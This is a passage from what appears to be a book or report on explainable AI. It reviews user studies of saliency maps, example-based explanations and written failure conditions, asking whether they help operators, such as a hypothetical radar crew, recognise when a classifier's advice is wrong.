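To learn when an aid errs, an operator must apply what the saliency maps of past cases showed to new cases. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. The participants saw 14 photographs and predicted whether a network would report a cat in seven of them and a horse in the other seven. With each photograph, they saw 12 similar ones from the training data and the network's results for them. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these examples, missed it in three, and falsely reported it in three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12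 examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

People who saw maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who did not, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Across both groups, participants' predictions were correct 79.4 per cent of the time when the network had correctly detected the animal, 46.9 per cent on false positives and 36.7 per cent on false negatives. The last two figures are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants expected the network to be right 67.3 per cent of the time, although it was right about only 6 of the 14 photographs.

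In discussing performance with maps in their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures for the network's errors, 49.2 per cent on false positives and 43.8 per cent on false negatives. If these figures describe the people who saw maps, those who did not must have scored about 45 and 30 per cent. Both groups would then have scored about 79 per cent on correct detections, and the maps would have helped almost only with the network's errors. This is an inference from the averages, and the researchers warn that their design does not support firm conclusions about each type of outcome.

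People in both groups tried to work out the answer for each photograph, but they would have scored higher by always predicting that the network would report the animal. The network did so, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs, so this strategy would have scored 71 per cent. People had some evidence for it from the examples, where the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12.

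The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84 per cent of those listed by people with maps were things a map can mark, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline, compared with 55 per cent for people without maps, who mentioned background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may distract people from causes of error that have no specific location in the image. They also note that someone who learns that a horse's legs matter still doesn't know how far the score will fall when grass hides them.

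### Judging the aid and judging the picture

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared the maps with no explanation. Of those 47, 55.3 per cent found benefits, 70.2 per cent found null effects and 29.8 per cent found harmful effects. The percentages total more than 100 because a study could find different effects in different conditions. They also give large and small effects equal weight. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of people's performance.

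The results depended strongly on people's task. In studies where they judged the AI, for example by predicting its label or looking for biases, saliency maps tended to help when the AI was wrong. Other studies asked people to judge the picture itself, and the few benefits came when the AI was right.

Müller attributes the difference to how people use the map. If a classifier reports a tumour and the map marks healthy tissue beside it, the misplaced mark gives someone checking the classifier evidence of a fault, but it draws the attention of a doctor looking for the tumour to the wrong spot. A correct map helps the doctor find the right place but gives the person checking the classifier little new information. In a medical study by Sayres and colleagues that Müller describes, maps improved diagnosis only when the disease was present, and they led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images.

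Operators with a classification aid have to do both jobs at once. If they already know where the evidence should be, a misplaced map will probably look wrong to them and serve as a warning, much as the psychological theory predicts. If they don't, they may take the colour as a hint about where the evidence is and be misled.

Saliency maps are little help when two classes look alike, even to people who are checking the AI. Müller reports that maps did not help people predict when a classifier would confuse two similar species of fox. The maps for correct and incorrect labels looked almost identical. In this case, the theory's multiplier is close to 1.

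Several studies in the review found that maps make people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. People seem to take colour on a sensible part of the picture as evidence that the label is right. In an experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, well-placed maps increased agreement whether or not the AI was correct. In another, by Cau and colleagues, maps increased agreement with the AI's low-confidence labels and reduced agreement with its high-confidence ones.

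Like the reassuring explanations that Dzindolet and colleagues gave, such maps could harm a radar crew that has learned to override alarms in the return corridor. The crew might start to accept some of those alarms.

Müller counted only measures of performance, such as accuracy, speed and agreement, and excluded measures of understanding and mental models. If people learned from maps to describe when a classifier fails, this would show up in the review only if those people also performed better on a task. Tasks in which people predict the AI's output come fairly close to testing a mental model, and results on these were mixed. The review is therefore stronger evidence about whether maps improve decisions than about what people learn from them.

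People learned consistently from saliency maps only when instructors used the maps as feedback in training to tell similar categories apart. These learners later classified more accurately. They had learned about the objects rather than the aid's errors, but an operator who can classify better unaided is also better placed to notice a wrong label. Maps might therefore be more useful in training than during operation.

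### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on two tasks. In the visual task, participants chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. There were five groups of 20 university students. One worked alone, one saw the AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with either a heatmap, a written explanation or the probability that the AI gave each option. The researchers made the heatmaps by moving a black square across each panel and recording how much the network's score changed.

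Students working alone solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles. The four groups with AI scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences among them, so nothing shown beside the AI's answer produced a detectable further gain. The AI solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles correctly, so a student who always accepted its answer would have scored about the same.

Cohen and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that people replaced with the right one. It was lowest with written explanations, at 16.2 per cent, and highest with probabilities, at 37.5 per cent. The heatmap and answer-only groups fell in between. These differences were not quite significant (*p* = 0.055), but each group had only 80 chances to recover, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. The groups also saw different selections of puzzles. The written explanations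 came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the heatmaps and probabilities came from a network trained on such puzzles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation's form.

Recovery is also a harder standard than a radar crew has to meet. A crew that distrusts a missile alarm can simply hold fire, but a student who rightly distrusts the AI must still solve the puzzle, which most could not do alone.

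A smaller experiment with 27 students measured the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately, and showed that the explanation raised confidence but not accuracy. The students solved 37.0 per cent of the puzzles alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing a heatmap or a written explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

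The verbal task used logic questions from the American law-school admission test and had no heatmap condition. The AI was again right 60 per cent of the time. Written explanations from ChatGPT-5 clearly helped on this task.

| What 20 people in each group saw | Accuracy | Agreement with correct answers | Recovery from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
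| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Only the group with the AI's explanations beat the always-accept baseline of 60. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit a verbal problem because they take the same form as the question. A reader can check whether a written reason follows from the passage, whereas a heatmap shows only a location. However, the two tasks used different AI systems, so the form of the problem may not be the only cause.

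This result counts against a broad reading of premise 4, because one kind of explanation helped people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. But even these readers failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

### Faithfulness and the search for bugs

A map can mislead even a careful reader if it does not reflect what the network computed. Adebayo and colleagues devised sanity checks to detect such maps. In one, they replaced a network's learned parameters with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it must depend mostly on features of the picture, such as its edges. According to Li and colleagues, only Grad-CAM and a method that uses the plain gradient of the score passed these checks.

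Passing that test rules out a gross fault but doesn't show that the map marks the right pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues propose a deletion test to check this. It blacks out pixels in the order of importance the map gives them and records how fast the classifier's score falls. In the invented lorry example, hiding the road lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, while hiding the lorry lowers it only to 0.8. A map that marks the road therefore passes and one that marks the lorry fails, although most viewers would prefer the lorry map.

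A weakness of the test is that a picture with parts blacked out is unlike anything the network normally receives. Petsiuk and colleagues note a similar problem with adding pixels to a blank background, where an oval patch might make the classifier report a balloon. Good scores on automatic tests are also weak evidence of usefulness to people, since Müller finds that these scores typically diverge from the results of user studies.

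Adebayo and colleagues then studied whether people could use maps to detect a faulty network. In their experiments, which Müller summarises, participants decided how strongly to recommend a classifier for sale. Some classifiers relied on a spurious correlation, a feature that coincided with a class in the training data but is unrelated to that class. Maps made participants less willing to recommend these classifiers, but participants did not reject them outright. For other faults, including wrongly labelled training data and re-initialised parameters, maps did not make judgements more realistic. Participants tended to ignore the maps and go by the labels. So even if a map changes when the network is damaged, as the sanity check requires, the person looking at it may not react.

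The researchers concluded in their 2022 paper, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, that the maps were of limited value. The word "unknown" matters because explanations can help people recognise a more obvious cue. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a classifier on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. People trusted it less once explanations showed that it relied on snow, which is easy to see and obviously isn't part of a wolf. If the cue were a slight difference in contrast between two cameras, a map might colour much of the picture without showing the viewer what the cue was.

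Defenders of saliency maps can reply that this is a reason to give the maps to people who know what to look for. Müller finds the most consistent evidence of benefits when the task is to find bugs or biases. In interviews, AI developers said maps helped them form and test hypotheses about which features a network used. Some also risked mistakes by ending their search after finding one apparent problem, or by judging it from only a few examples.

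A picture from Petsiuk and colleagues shows how such a search might go. It contains several sheep, one of which the network labelled a cow. The map for "cow" marked the only black sheep, which suggested that the training data had contained few black sheep. An engineer could collect a few hundred photographs of black sheep and measure how often the network labelled them cows. If the rate were high, "a black sheep may be labelled 'cow'" would be a failure condition that anyone could learn without seeing a map.

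This reply limits premise 4 but does not refute it. The engineer can use the map to form a guess, and the guess becomes worth teaching once it is tested, but an operator with one picture and perhaps a minute cannot run the test.

### Sonar and medical images

About 69 per cent of the studies in Müller's review used pictures from general collections that laypeople can classify easily. Six used medical images, one used sonar images and none used radar. In the sonar study, Richard and colleagues (2023) found that maps did not make experts more accurate at classifying images of mines. Müller also lists their study among those in which maps slowed people down or overloaded them.

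Maps usually failed to help medical experts too. Jungmann and colleagues found no gain in diagnostic accuracy from maps alone, but they did find one when the display also showed the AI's predictions and confidence scores. The best display may also depend on the user's experience. In a study by Famiglini and colleagues on detecting bone fractures, more experienced radiologists did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones. The colour scheme mattered more for less experienced radiologists, who did better with an ordinary heatmap than with a map that used red for a fracture and blue for none.

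Müller thinks saliency maps are most likely to help when the difficulty is finding something. Research on visual inspection has long shown that correct highlights help people detect targets, while wrong highlights make them miss real targets and report false ones. The review could not test whether saliency maps have the same benefit, because the relevant studies compared people who had the AI's advice and maps with people who had neither.

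If Müller is right, a sonar operator searching a wide scan of the seabed might benefit from a map that marks a possible mine. An operator who already has the contact centred on the screen and must decide whether it is a mine or a rock would learn little from colour on it. Radar crews are usually in the second operator's position, because the system has already found the track. A display for the invented network could mark the measurements that mattered instead of parts of a picture, but it would probably mark "steep descent" for both a missile and a silent jet that dive in the same way.

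## Explanations by example

A display could show recorded tracks that resemble the new one, along with what each turned out to be, instead of marking the measurements that mattered. Unlike a saliency map, these examples can show whether the aid was right about similar cases. They are therefore a harder test of premise 4, that explanations do not make up for the missing list of errors.

### How designers choose examples

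*Comparables XAI* (2026), a paper on explaining AI estimates through comparable cases, lists prototypes, nearest neighbours and counterfactuals as typical kinds of example.

Nearest neighbours are the recorded cases closest to the current one in the network's feature space. Engineers run every recorded case through the network and store the output of one of its last layers, a list of numbers called the case's features. When a new case arrives with features *z*, the software looks for stored cases whose features *z*ᵢ are close to *z*, measured by either ordinary distance, ‖*z* − *z*ᵢ‖, or cosine similarity, *z* · *z*ᵢ / (‖*z*‖ ‖*z*ᵢ‖), which compares only the directions of the two vectors.

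The choice of similarity measure can change which cases the operator sees. Suppose a network reduces each track to two numbers, and the new track is (3, 4). Recorded track A is (3, 5) and recorded track B is (6, 8). A is at a distance of 1 and B at a distance of 5, so an aid that uses ordinary distance shows A. An aid that uses cosine similarity shows B, because B lies in exactly the same direction as the new track and so has a similarity of 1, compared with 0.995 for A.

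A prototype is a typical member of a class, such as the missile track with the smallest average distance to all the other missile tracks. A crew would see the same prototype at every missile alarm. It could show them that the current track is odd for a missile, but not how well the aid had classified other tracks that were odd in the same way.

A counterfactual is the case closest to the present one that gets a different label. The software searches for the *x′* that minimises the distance to *x* while *h*(*x′*) ≠ *h*(*x*). The display might read: "At a descent angle of 20 degrees instead of 35, no alarm." This message describes the decision boundary near the track. The crew would still have to know what else descends at 35 degrees, as with the four lines in the first crew's manual.

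Counterfactuals can help people learn a task. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues on judging blood alcohol levels. People who had practised with counterfactuals got 63.6 per cent of new cases right, compared with 59.0 per cent for a control group. But the system they learned from was a standard formula, and they were learning what it computes rather than when it makes errors.

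### An alarm with mixed neighbours

The second crew's network raises an alarm on a track in the return corridor, and the display shows the eight nearest recorded tracks with the analysts' labels. Five were missiles and three were friendly jets coming in to land. If these tracks are representative, the alarm has about a 0.625 chance of being true. This is below the crew's threshold of 0.8, so they should override it, even though nobody has told them about the corridor. They may also notice that all three jets were heading for the same runway, and so discover the failure condition themselves.

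Suppose the crew accepts an alarm only if at least seven of its eight neighbours were missiles, and that the neighbours are like random draws from similar recorded tracks. Missiles made up 60 per cent of those tracks inside the corridor and 97.5 per cent outside it. The crew would then accept about 11 per cent of the alarms inside the corridor and 98 per cent of those outside. They would score about 67 on the 100 alarms, compared with 70 for a crew that knew about the corridor and 50 for one that accepted every alarm.

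The number of neighbours displayed matters. All eight would be missiles for fewer than 2 per cent of the corridor alarms, but if the display showed only two, both would be missiles for 36 per cent.

The calculation also depends on the network's features placing corridor tracks near one another. If the features do not reflect where the runway is, every alarm's neighbours come from the same pool, 90 per cent of which were missiles. The crew would then reject about a fifth of all alarms roughly at random and score about 41, which is worse than if they had no examples and accepted every alarm.

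### Neighbours of baseball photographs

In the baseball experiment by Glasgow and colleagues, the 149 participants judged 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For each photograph, they said whether it was about baseball and then predicted the classifier's output. Besides the photographs and feedback, a second group of participants saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, shown in a row beneath it in the second and third blocks.

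In the last block, people who saw neighbours made 14.3 correct predictions out of 20 on average, compared with 12.8 for the controls. Seeing neighbours clearly helped, but those people still scored only just above the always-accept baseline of 14.

People seem to have followed the neighbours fairly directly. They outperformed the controls by the most when a photograph's neighbours mostly belonged to the class that the classifier chose, and did worse than the controls when few neighbours did. The researchers had picked photographs whose neighbours would often belong to a different class from the photograph itself, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to the effect of neighbours in ordinary use. Some participants formed a more general idea of the classifier. One wrote that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves.

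The neighbours also affected what people saw in the photographs. In the first block, before any neighbours appeared, the second group classified 98.9 per cent of the photographs correctly. Their accuracy fell to 92.4 per cent in the second block and 93.4 per cent in the third, while the controls stayed at about 98 per cent. An earlier version of the paper by Glasgow and colleagues shows two photographs for which the gap between the groups was much larger. The controls classified these correctly 99 per cent of the time, but people who saw neighbours were right only 73 per cent of the time on one and 56 per cent on the other.

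The researchers suggest that people had begun to "mechanomorphize" themselves, or to see the pictures as the classifier did. Some participants may instead have let their prediction of the classifier's answer influence their own, since they had to give both for the same photograph. Either way, out of every 20 photographs, people predicted the classifier correctly on about 1.5 more and recognised the subject correctly on about one fewer. That could leave an operator worse off, since recognising the object is the surest way to catch a wrong label. A designer could reduce the risk by having operators classify the object before the neighbours appear.

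### Thinking aloud with examples

The best evidence that examples can improve reliance comes from a small study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). Half of the 26 participants used details such as a person's age, job and education to judge whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The others read short online biographies and picked each person's profession from a list of five. The AI was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

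Each participant first answered 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases in a different order with the AI's advice, and thought aloud as they decided. Eight cases came with a feature-based explanation, which used bars or coloured words to show how much each detail had contributed to the prediction. The other eight came with the two nearest training cases, each with the AI's label and the true one.

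| Correct answers (per cent) | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| AI's advice with features | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| AI's advice with examples | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| Always accepting the AI | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The gain from examples over working alone was statistically significant for biographies (*p* = 0.04) but not quite for income (*p* = 0.07). People did more than copy the neighbours' true labels, which would have been correct only 63 per cent of the time on income and 60 per cent on biographies.

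With the counts for both tasks combined, people answered correctly 88 per cent of the time when the AI was right, whichever kind of explanation they saw. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 44 per cent of the time with examples and 21 per cent with features. Examples therefore helped them to reject wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice, which very few kinds of explanation have achieved.

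Chen and colleagues identify three ways participants came to override the AI. Some had a strong intuition about the answer. One, for instance, ignored a prediction of low income because they knew that truck drivers can be well paid. Others used what they knew about the features to find fault with the explanation, and some saw signs that the AI was unreliable on the case in question.

Examples seem to have worked better than features on all three routes. Coloured words drew attention away from the biography, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading. Examples let people read the case and form an opinion first. They also taught people new features to look for. One participant noticed that the current biography and both of its neighbours mentioned sophisticated art venues. The neighbours were professors, so the participant rightly rejected the AI's answer, "teacher".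 With bars and colours, people had to judge whether the AI had given a feature the right weight, and some rejected correct advice over a trivial disagreement about that weight.

The third route made the biggest difference. The combined counts for both tasks show how much the AI's record on the two neighbours revealed about the current case.

| AI's labels for the two neighbours | AI right on current case | AI wrong on current case | Correct final answers when AI was wrong |
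|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93 | 33 | 9 |
| One right, one wrong | 37 | 22 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 23 | 20 |

Whenever the AI was wrong on both neighbours, it was also wrong on the current case. People can see this failure condition on the screen, and they used it without any training, answering correctly 20 times out of 23. This counts against the strong reading of premise 3, that no teachable, visible condition picks out the errors. But the condition picked out only 23 of the 78 errors. One wrong neighbour gave no warning, since it occurred 28 per cent of the time whether the AI was right or wrong. Two correctly labelled neighbours could mislead people. When the AI was still wrong on the current case, people found the right answer only 9 times out of 33.

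The condition might also disappear with a neural network. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so they would seldom misclassify neighbours drawn from it. To keep the condition, designers would have to take the neighbours from labelled cases kept out of training.

The researchers deliberately included many errors in the experiment, but on ordinary data the income classifier was right 80.8 per cent of the time. If people responded to correct and incorrect advice on such data as they did in the experiment, they would be right about 81 per cent of the time with examples and 73 per cent with features. If all mistakes were equally bad, using examples would therefore be no better than accepting everything. But with the radar crew's payoffs (1 for accepting correct advice, −4 for accepting wrong advice), people would score about 26 per 100 cases with examples, 7 with features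 and 4 by accepting everything.

Chen and colleagues treat their figures as exploratory, and thinking aloud may have made participants examine the examples more carefully. They argue that examples should especially help people who know little about the task, because spotting an unreliable prediction takes no expertise. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8 to 52.5 per cent with examples. However, people chosen for their low scores will usually do better next time anyway, and these five would have done better still by accepting every prediction.

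Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Eleven preferred features and ten preferred examples, but seven of the eleven who preferred features had performed better with examples. An air force that chose a display based on its operators' preferences could easily choose the less helpful one.

Kenny and colleagues repeated the income task with 14 language models in place of people. All 14 models' rankings of the three conditions correlated positively with the human ranking, and four matched it exactly. However, half of all possible rankings of three conditions would correlate positively. The models' answers also do not show whether a person would have the time or attention to use examples.

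### Examples without answers

In a larger experiment, examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. The 274 participants in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* identified birds in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species. They answered, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 photographs.

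One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw a map of the pixels that contributed to it, and a third saw the two nearest training photographs. A fourth saw those photographs with maps laid over them. The study measured how often people changed a wrong answer to match correct advice, and how often they kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

| Shown with the AI's suggestion (per cent) | Changed to match correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
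|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1 | 88.8 | 59.7 | 66.9 |
| Features | 33.1 | 83.7 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Examples | 49.0 | 79.3 | 58.1 | 65.4 |
| Both | 50.4 | 72.7 | 57.8 | 63.4 |

The two groups that saw examples, taken together, accepted correct advice significantly more often than the group that saw only features. They also gave up their own correct answers significantly more often than the group with no explanation. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and no kind of explanation produced higher final accuracy than the suggestion alone. Combining features with examples did not help either. The researchers suspect that it gave people too much to look at.

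In the second part of the study, participants used the explanation to guess the AI's suggestion for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it had suggested, people who saw examples guessed the suggestion 33.6 percentage points more often than those who saw features. This is not very surprising, since two pictures of the suggested species largely reveal the answer. But the result shows that an explanation can improve fidelity without improving reliance.

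The results most likely differ because the neighbours in the bird study had no labels. Chen's participants could see that the AI had been wrong about a similar case, whereas the bird-watchers saw two photographs that looked like the bird in question, which would reassure most people. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why examples did not improve decisions in an earlier study by Wang and Yin, which showed only examples that the AI had classified correctly. But the bird study also used pictures instead of text and did not ask people to think aloud, so a direct test would have to show the same birds with and without labels.

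The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that examples often made people rely more on predictions, even when the predictions were wrong, as did explanations in the form of rules.

### Similar to the network, similar to the operator

Neighbours that all come from the predicted class will usually look like evidence for it. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, also showed people neighbours from other likely classes. Sixty people without special knowledge of birds each looked at 30 photographs and judged whether a network had labelled each one correctly. The network was wrong on about half of them. One group saw the five nearest photographs from the predicted species. The other saw the nearest photograph from each of the five species the network ranked most likely.

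People who saw only the predicted species rejected 22.3 per cent of the wrong labels, while those who saw five species rejected 49.3 per cent. The second group also accepted fewer of the correct labels (79.8 per cent, compared with 91.0), but its overall accuracy was higher (64.6 per cent, compared with 54.6). As in the Bayesian Teaching experiment, the benefit of examples depended on which ones people saw. A Caspian tern, for example, looks like a good match for an elegant tern when people cannot compare the two species side by side.

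Showing the rival species made people more suspicious, but it also helped them tell wrong labels from correct ones. Their *d′*, which measures this ability, rose from about 0.58 to 0.82. The network was right on 88.6 per cent of ordinary test photographs. If people responded the same way at that rate, showing the rival species would lower accuracy from 83 to 76 per cent, because people would doubt so many correct labels. Under the radar crew's payoffs, however, it would raise the score from about 45 to 48 per 100 cases, compared with 43 for accepting every label.

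A radar display could explain each alarm by example, showing beside it the recorded missile and the recorded friendly jet most similar to the new track. If the crew could not see any difference between the two examples, they would at least know that the track's appearance was not enough to identify it.

Nguyen and colleagues also used an accurate bird classifier's features to compare each photograph with its nearest neighbour from each likely species, and chose the species with the closest match. This was right only 60.2 per cent of the time. A vote among the 20 nearest photographs was right 85.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as the classifier itself. An operator can look at four or five pictures but hardly at 20, so the neighbours on the screen may be a much worse guide than the features the software used to choose them.

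Another problem with Glasgow's neighbours was that the researchers picked them from a two-dimensional map of the classifier's 4,096 features. Two photographs could be close together on the map and still differ in ways that affected their classification. Photographs that are close on such a map, or in the network's own features, also may not look similar to a person.

Even good neighbours differ from the current case, and the operator has to judge whether the difference matters. *Comparables XAI* compares this to valuing a house, where an appraiser selects similar properties and adjusts their prices for differences such as size. An appraiser knows roughly how much another bedroom adds to the price, but radar operators may have no idea how much it matters that a neighbouring track descended much more slowly at the same angle.

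### Unfamiliar objects

Every new track has nearest neighbours, even if the network was trained on nothing like it. If an enemy introduces a decoy that flies roughly like an anti-radiation missile, the display will still show eight recorded tracks. If all eight were missiles, the alarm will look strongly supported to the crew.

Showing the distance to each neighbour would help in some cases. If recorded missiles typically lie within 1 unit of their nearest neighbour and the new track lies 6 units from its own, the crew has a reason to doubt the comparison. But if the network's features don't capture what makes the decoy different, it may lie close to the missiles, and the distance would then give the crew no warning.

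The closest available evidence comes from pictures altered to make a classifier err. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the network's label and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or the three nearest training photographs from the predicted class. About a third of the photographs contained small changes calculated to make the network misclassify them.

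On altered photographs from a collection of mostly everyday objects, people who saw neighbours judged the label correctly 75.1 per cent of the time, about 4 percentage points more often than people who saw only the confidence score. When the network labels a bee-eater a lorikeet, for example, three photographs of lorikeets, with their distinctive blue and orange plumage, make the error fairly obvious. But on altered photographs of dogs, both neighbours and heatmaps tended to make people accept the wrong label. The breed the network chose was often nearly identical to the real one, so the neighbours also looked like the dog in the photograph.

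The experiment used altered pictures of familiar kinds of object, so it did not test new kinds. It suggests that seeing neighbours helps a user notice a wrong label if the user can see how the object differs from them. A radar crew looking at a decoy designed to resemble a missile would probably have the same difficulty as the people judging dogs.

In the experiment, neighbours apparently gave people information that they could not get from the network's confidence score, even though the network computes its label from the same features that determine the neighbours. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted to match the ordinary mix of easy and hard ones, people who saw both neighbours and confidence scores were right 82.9 per cent of the time. A fixed rule that accepted the label whenever confidence was high enough was right 81.1 per cent of the time, and people who saw only confidence scores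 did worse than the rule.

### Experts and time

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated the everyday-objects test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0 per cent of the time. The groups were very small and there was no group without explanations, so it is impossible to say whether either display improved on the confidence score alone. The participants were also experts on networks rather than on the objects in the photographs.

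Knowledge of the objects being classified may not protect people from misleading examples. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which bird experts were more easily misled than others when the examples fitted the AI's wrong suggestion. Experts may pay closer attention to fine similarities, and so find a good match more convincing. The paper also cites a clinical study by Du and colleagues, in which how often people accepted the recommendation did not differ significantly between example-based and feature-based explanations.

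Examples also take time to inspect. Comments from Chen's participants suggest that examples can feel slower and more demanding than coloured words, though the study reports no measured times. Computing adds little delay. The *PCNN* system took only about 0.06 seconds per photograph, even with a second network comparing each one with ten neighbours.

A crew with a minute to decide might manage to look at eight recorded tracks, but a crew with 10 seconds would not. The display could reduce the tracks to a count, such as "5 of 8 were missiles", which takes a second to read. But the crew would not see that all three jets were landing, or that none of the eight tracks looked much like the one on the screen. Crews could notice such things more easily before a watch, when they have time to go through whole groups of similar tracks and work out what the wrongly labelled ones have in common.

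## Teaching written failure conditions for learned classifiers

Engineers could do that sorting in advance and give the crew the result in writing, like the card for the invented rule. The card's writer could derive the failure condition from the manual and the flying programme. For a neural network, someone has to find the condition in a record of the network's errors and then word it so that a crew can apply it. If they succeed, premise 3 (that a learned classifier's errors fall under no condition an operator can state) is false for that network.

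### Three kinds of rule

An engineer could write three quite different kinds of rule about the second crew's network, and only one of them is a failure condition.

When a rule explains a single output, as the counterfactual message about a track's descent angle does, the crew learns only the part of the decision boundary near that track.

An engineer can imitate the whole network with a short list of rules by fitting the rules to the network's outputs and counting how often the two agree. Suppose a four-line list agrees with the network on 95 of 100 tracks, and the network is wrong about 10 of the 100. All five disagreements could fall among those 10 errors, in which case a crew that had learned the list perfectly would mispredict the network on half the tracks where it fails. Even a perfect imitation would give this crew only what the first crew already has, which is a complete decision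 boundary without a list of errors.

A failure condition describes when the network errs: "Four in ten missile alarms are false when the radar first detects the track at short range." The crew then knows which alarms to doubt, even though they don't learn why the network errs in those cases.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) similarly distinguish explanations of why a system produced an output from "behavior descriptions", which describe how the system has performed on a group of cases.

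### Explaining one dose at a time

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on what people learn from rules about single outputs. In each, 45 Dutch participants imagined that they were diabetes patients choosing an insulin dose before a meal. A fictitious system advised a higher or lower dose than usual. One group also saw a rule that gave the threshold at which the advice would have changed, such as a temperature or a number of hours slept. Another group saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which different advice had been correct. The rest saw no explanation.

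In the first experiment, people studied 18 situations, then predicted the advice in 30 new ones and picked which of three factors had determined that advice. Those who had seen rules picked the correct factor more often than either of the other groups, but were not significantly better at predicting the advice. They also felt they understood the system better, although across all participants this feeling had no detectable relation to scores.

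In the second experiment, the system used slightly wrong thresholds. For example, it raised the dose for heat only above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. Its failure condition for heat was a temperature between 27 and 31 degrees, which would fit easily on a card. People could read the upper edge of that range from the rules on the screen, but they had to work out the lower edge from 18 practice cases with feedback. The system got six of those cases wrong, and two other factors also had faulty thresholds.

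Neither kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate on the 30 test cases. Both made them follow the advice more often, though the result for rules was only just significant (*p* = 0.049) after the researchers excluded one participant who had mostly ignored the advice.

The researchers conclude that explanations persuade people even when the advice is wrong. They measured how often people followed advice overall, without counting wrong advice separately, but the arithmetic supports their conclusion. There were only two doses to choose from, so anyone who rejected wrong advice chose the right dose. The system was right two thirds of the time. If people follow such advice 12 percentage points more often and become no more accurate, they must be accepting correct advice 9 points more often and wrong advice 18 points more often.

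Participants said afterwards that they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and several wanted to know the reason behind a rule. The experiment had about 15 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. But the system followed written rules and the explanations described those rules accurately, so a neural network would probably have been harder to learn. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is another reason for caution. Explanations that listed ingredients helped people predict the aid's answers as well as explanations that showed similar meals, but they were less helpful for catching the aid's errors.

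### Choosing what to teach

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, start from the errors instead. They look for regions, meaning groups of similar cases, in which a person should change how they use the aid. This is slightly different from finding where the aid errs, because a person who is wrong about 50 per cent of the cases in a region should still leave them to an aid that is wrong about 30 per cent.

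The method assumes that people learn from examples. Someone who has learned a lesson from case *z*ᵢ applies it to a new case *z* if

*K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) > *γ*ᵢ,

where *K* measures how similar the two cases are and *γ*ᵢ sets how far the lesson extends. If several lessons apply, they vote, and the more similar examples count for more. If none applies, the person falls back on old habits. The software chooses the lessons as follows:

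1. Take labelled cases that were not used to train the aid, and mark each "rely" or "override" according to whether the aid or the person is likelier to be right.
2. Estimate what an untrained person would do on each case.
3. For every possible example, consider regions of different sizes around it. The designer can require that some minimum share of the cases in a region, up to all of them, have the same mark as the example.
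4. Add the example and region that would remove the most mistakes, given the lessons already chosen, and repeat.

Step 4 is called greedy selection because the software always picks the lesson that would correct the most additional decisions, even if another choice would lead to a better overall set. Suppose lesson A would correct eight decisions, B six, and C four. If A's eight include five of B's six but none of C's four, the software picks A and then C, because B would add only one correction.

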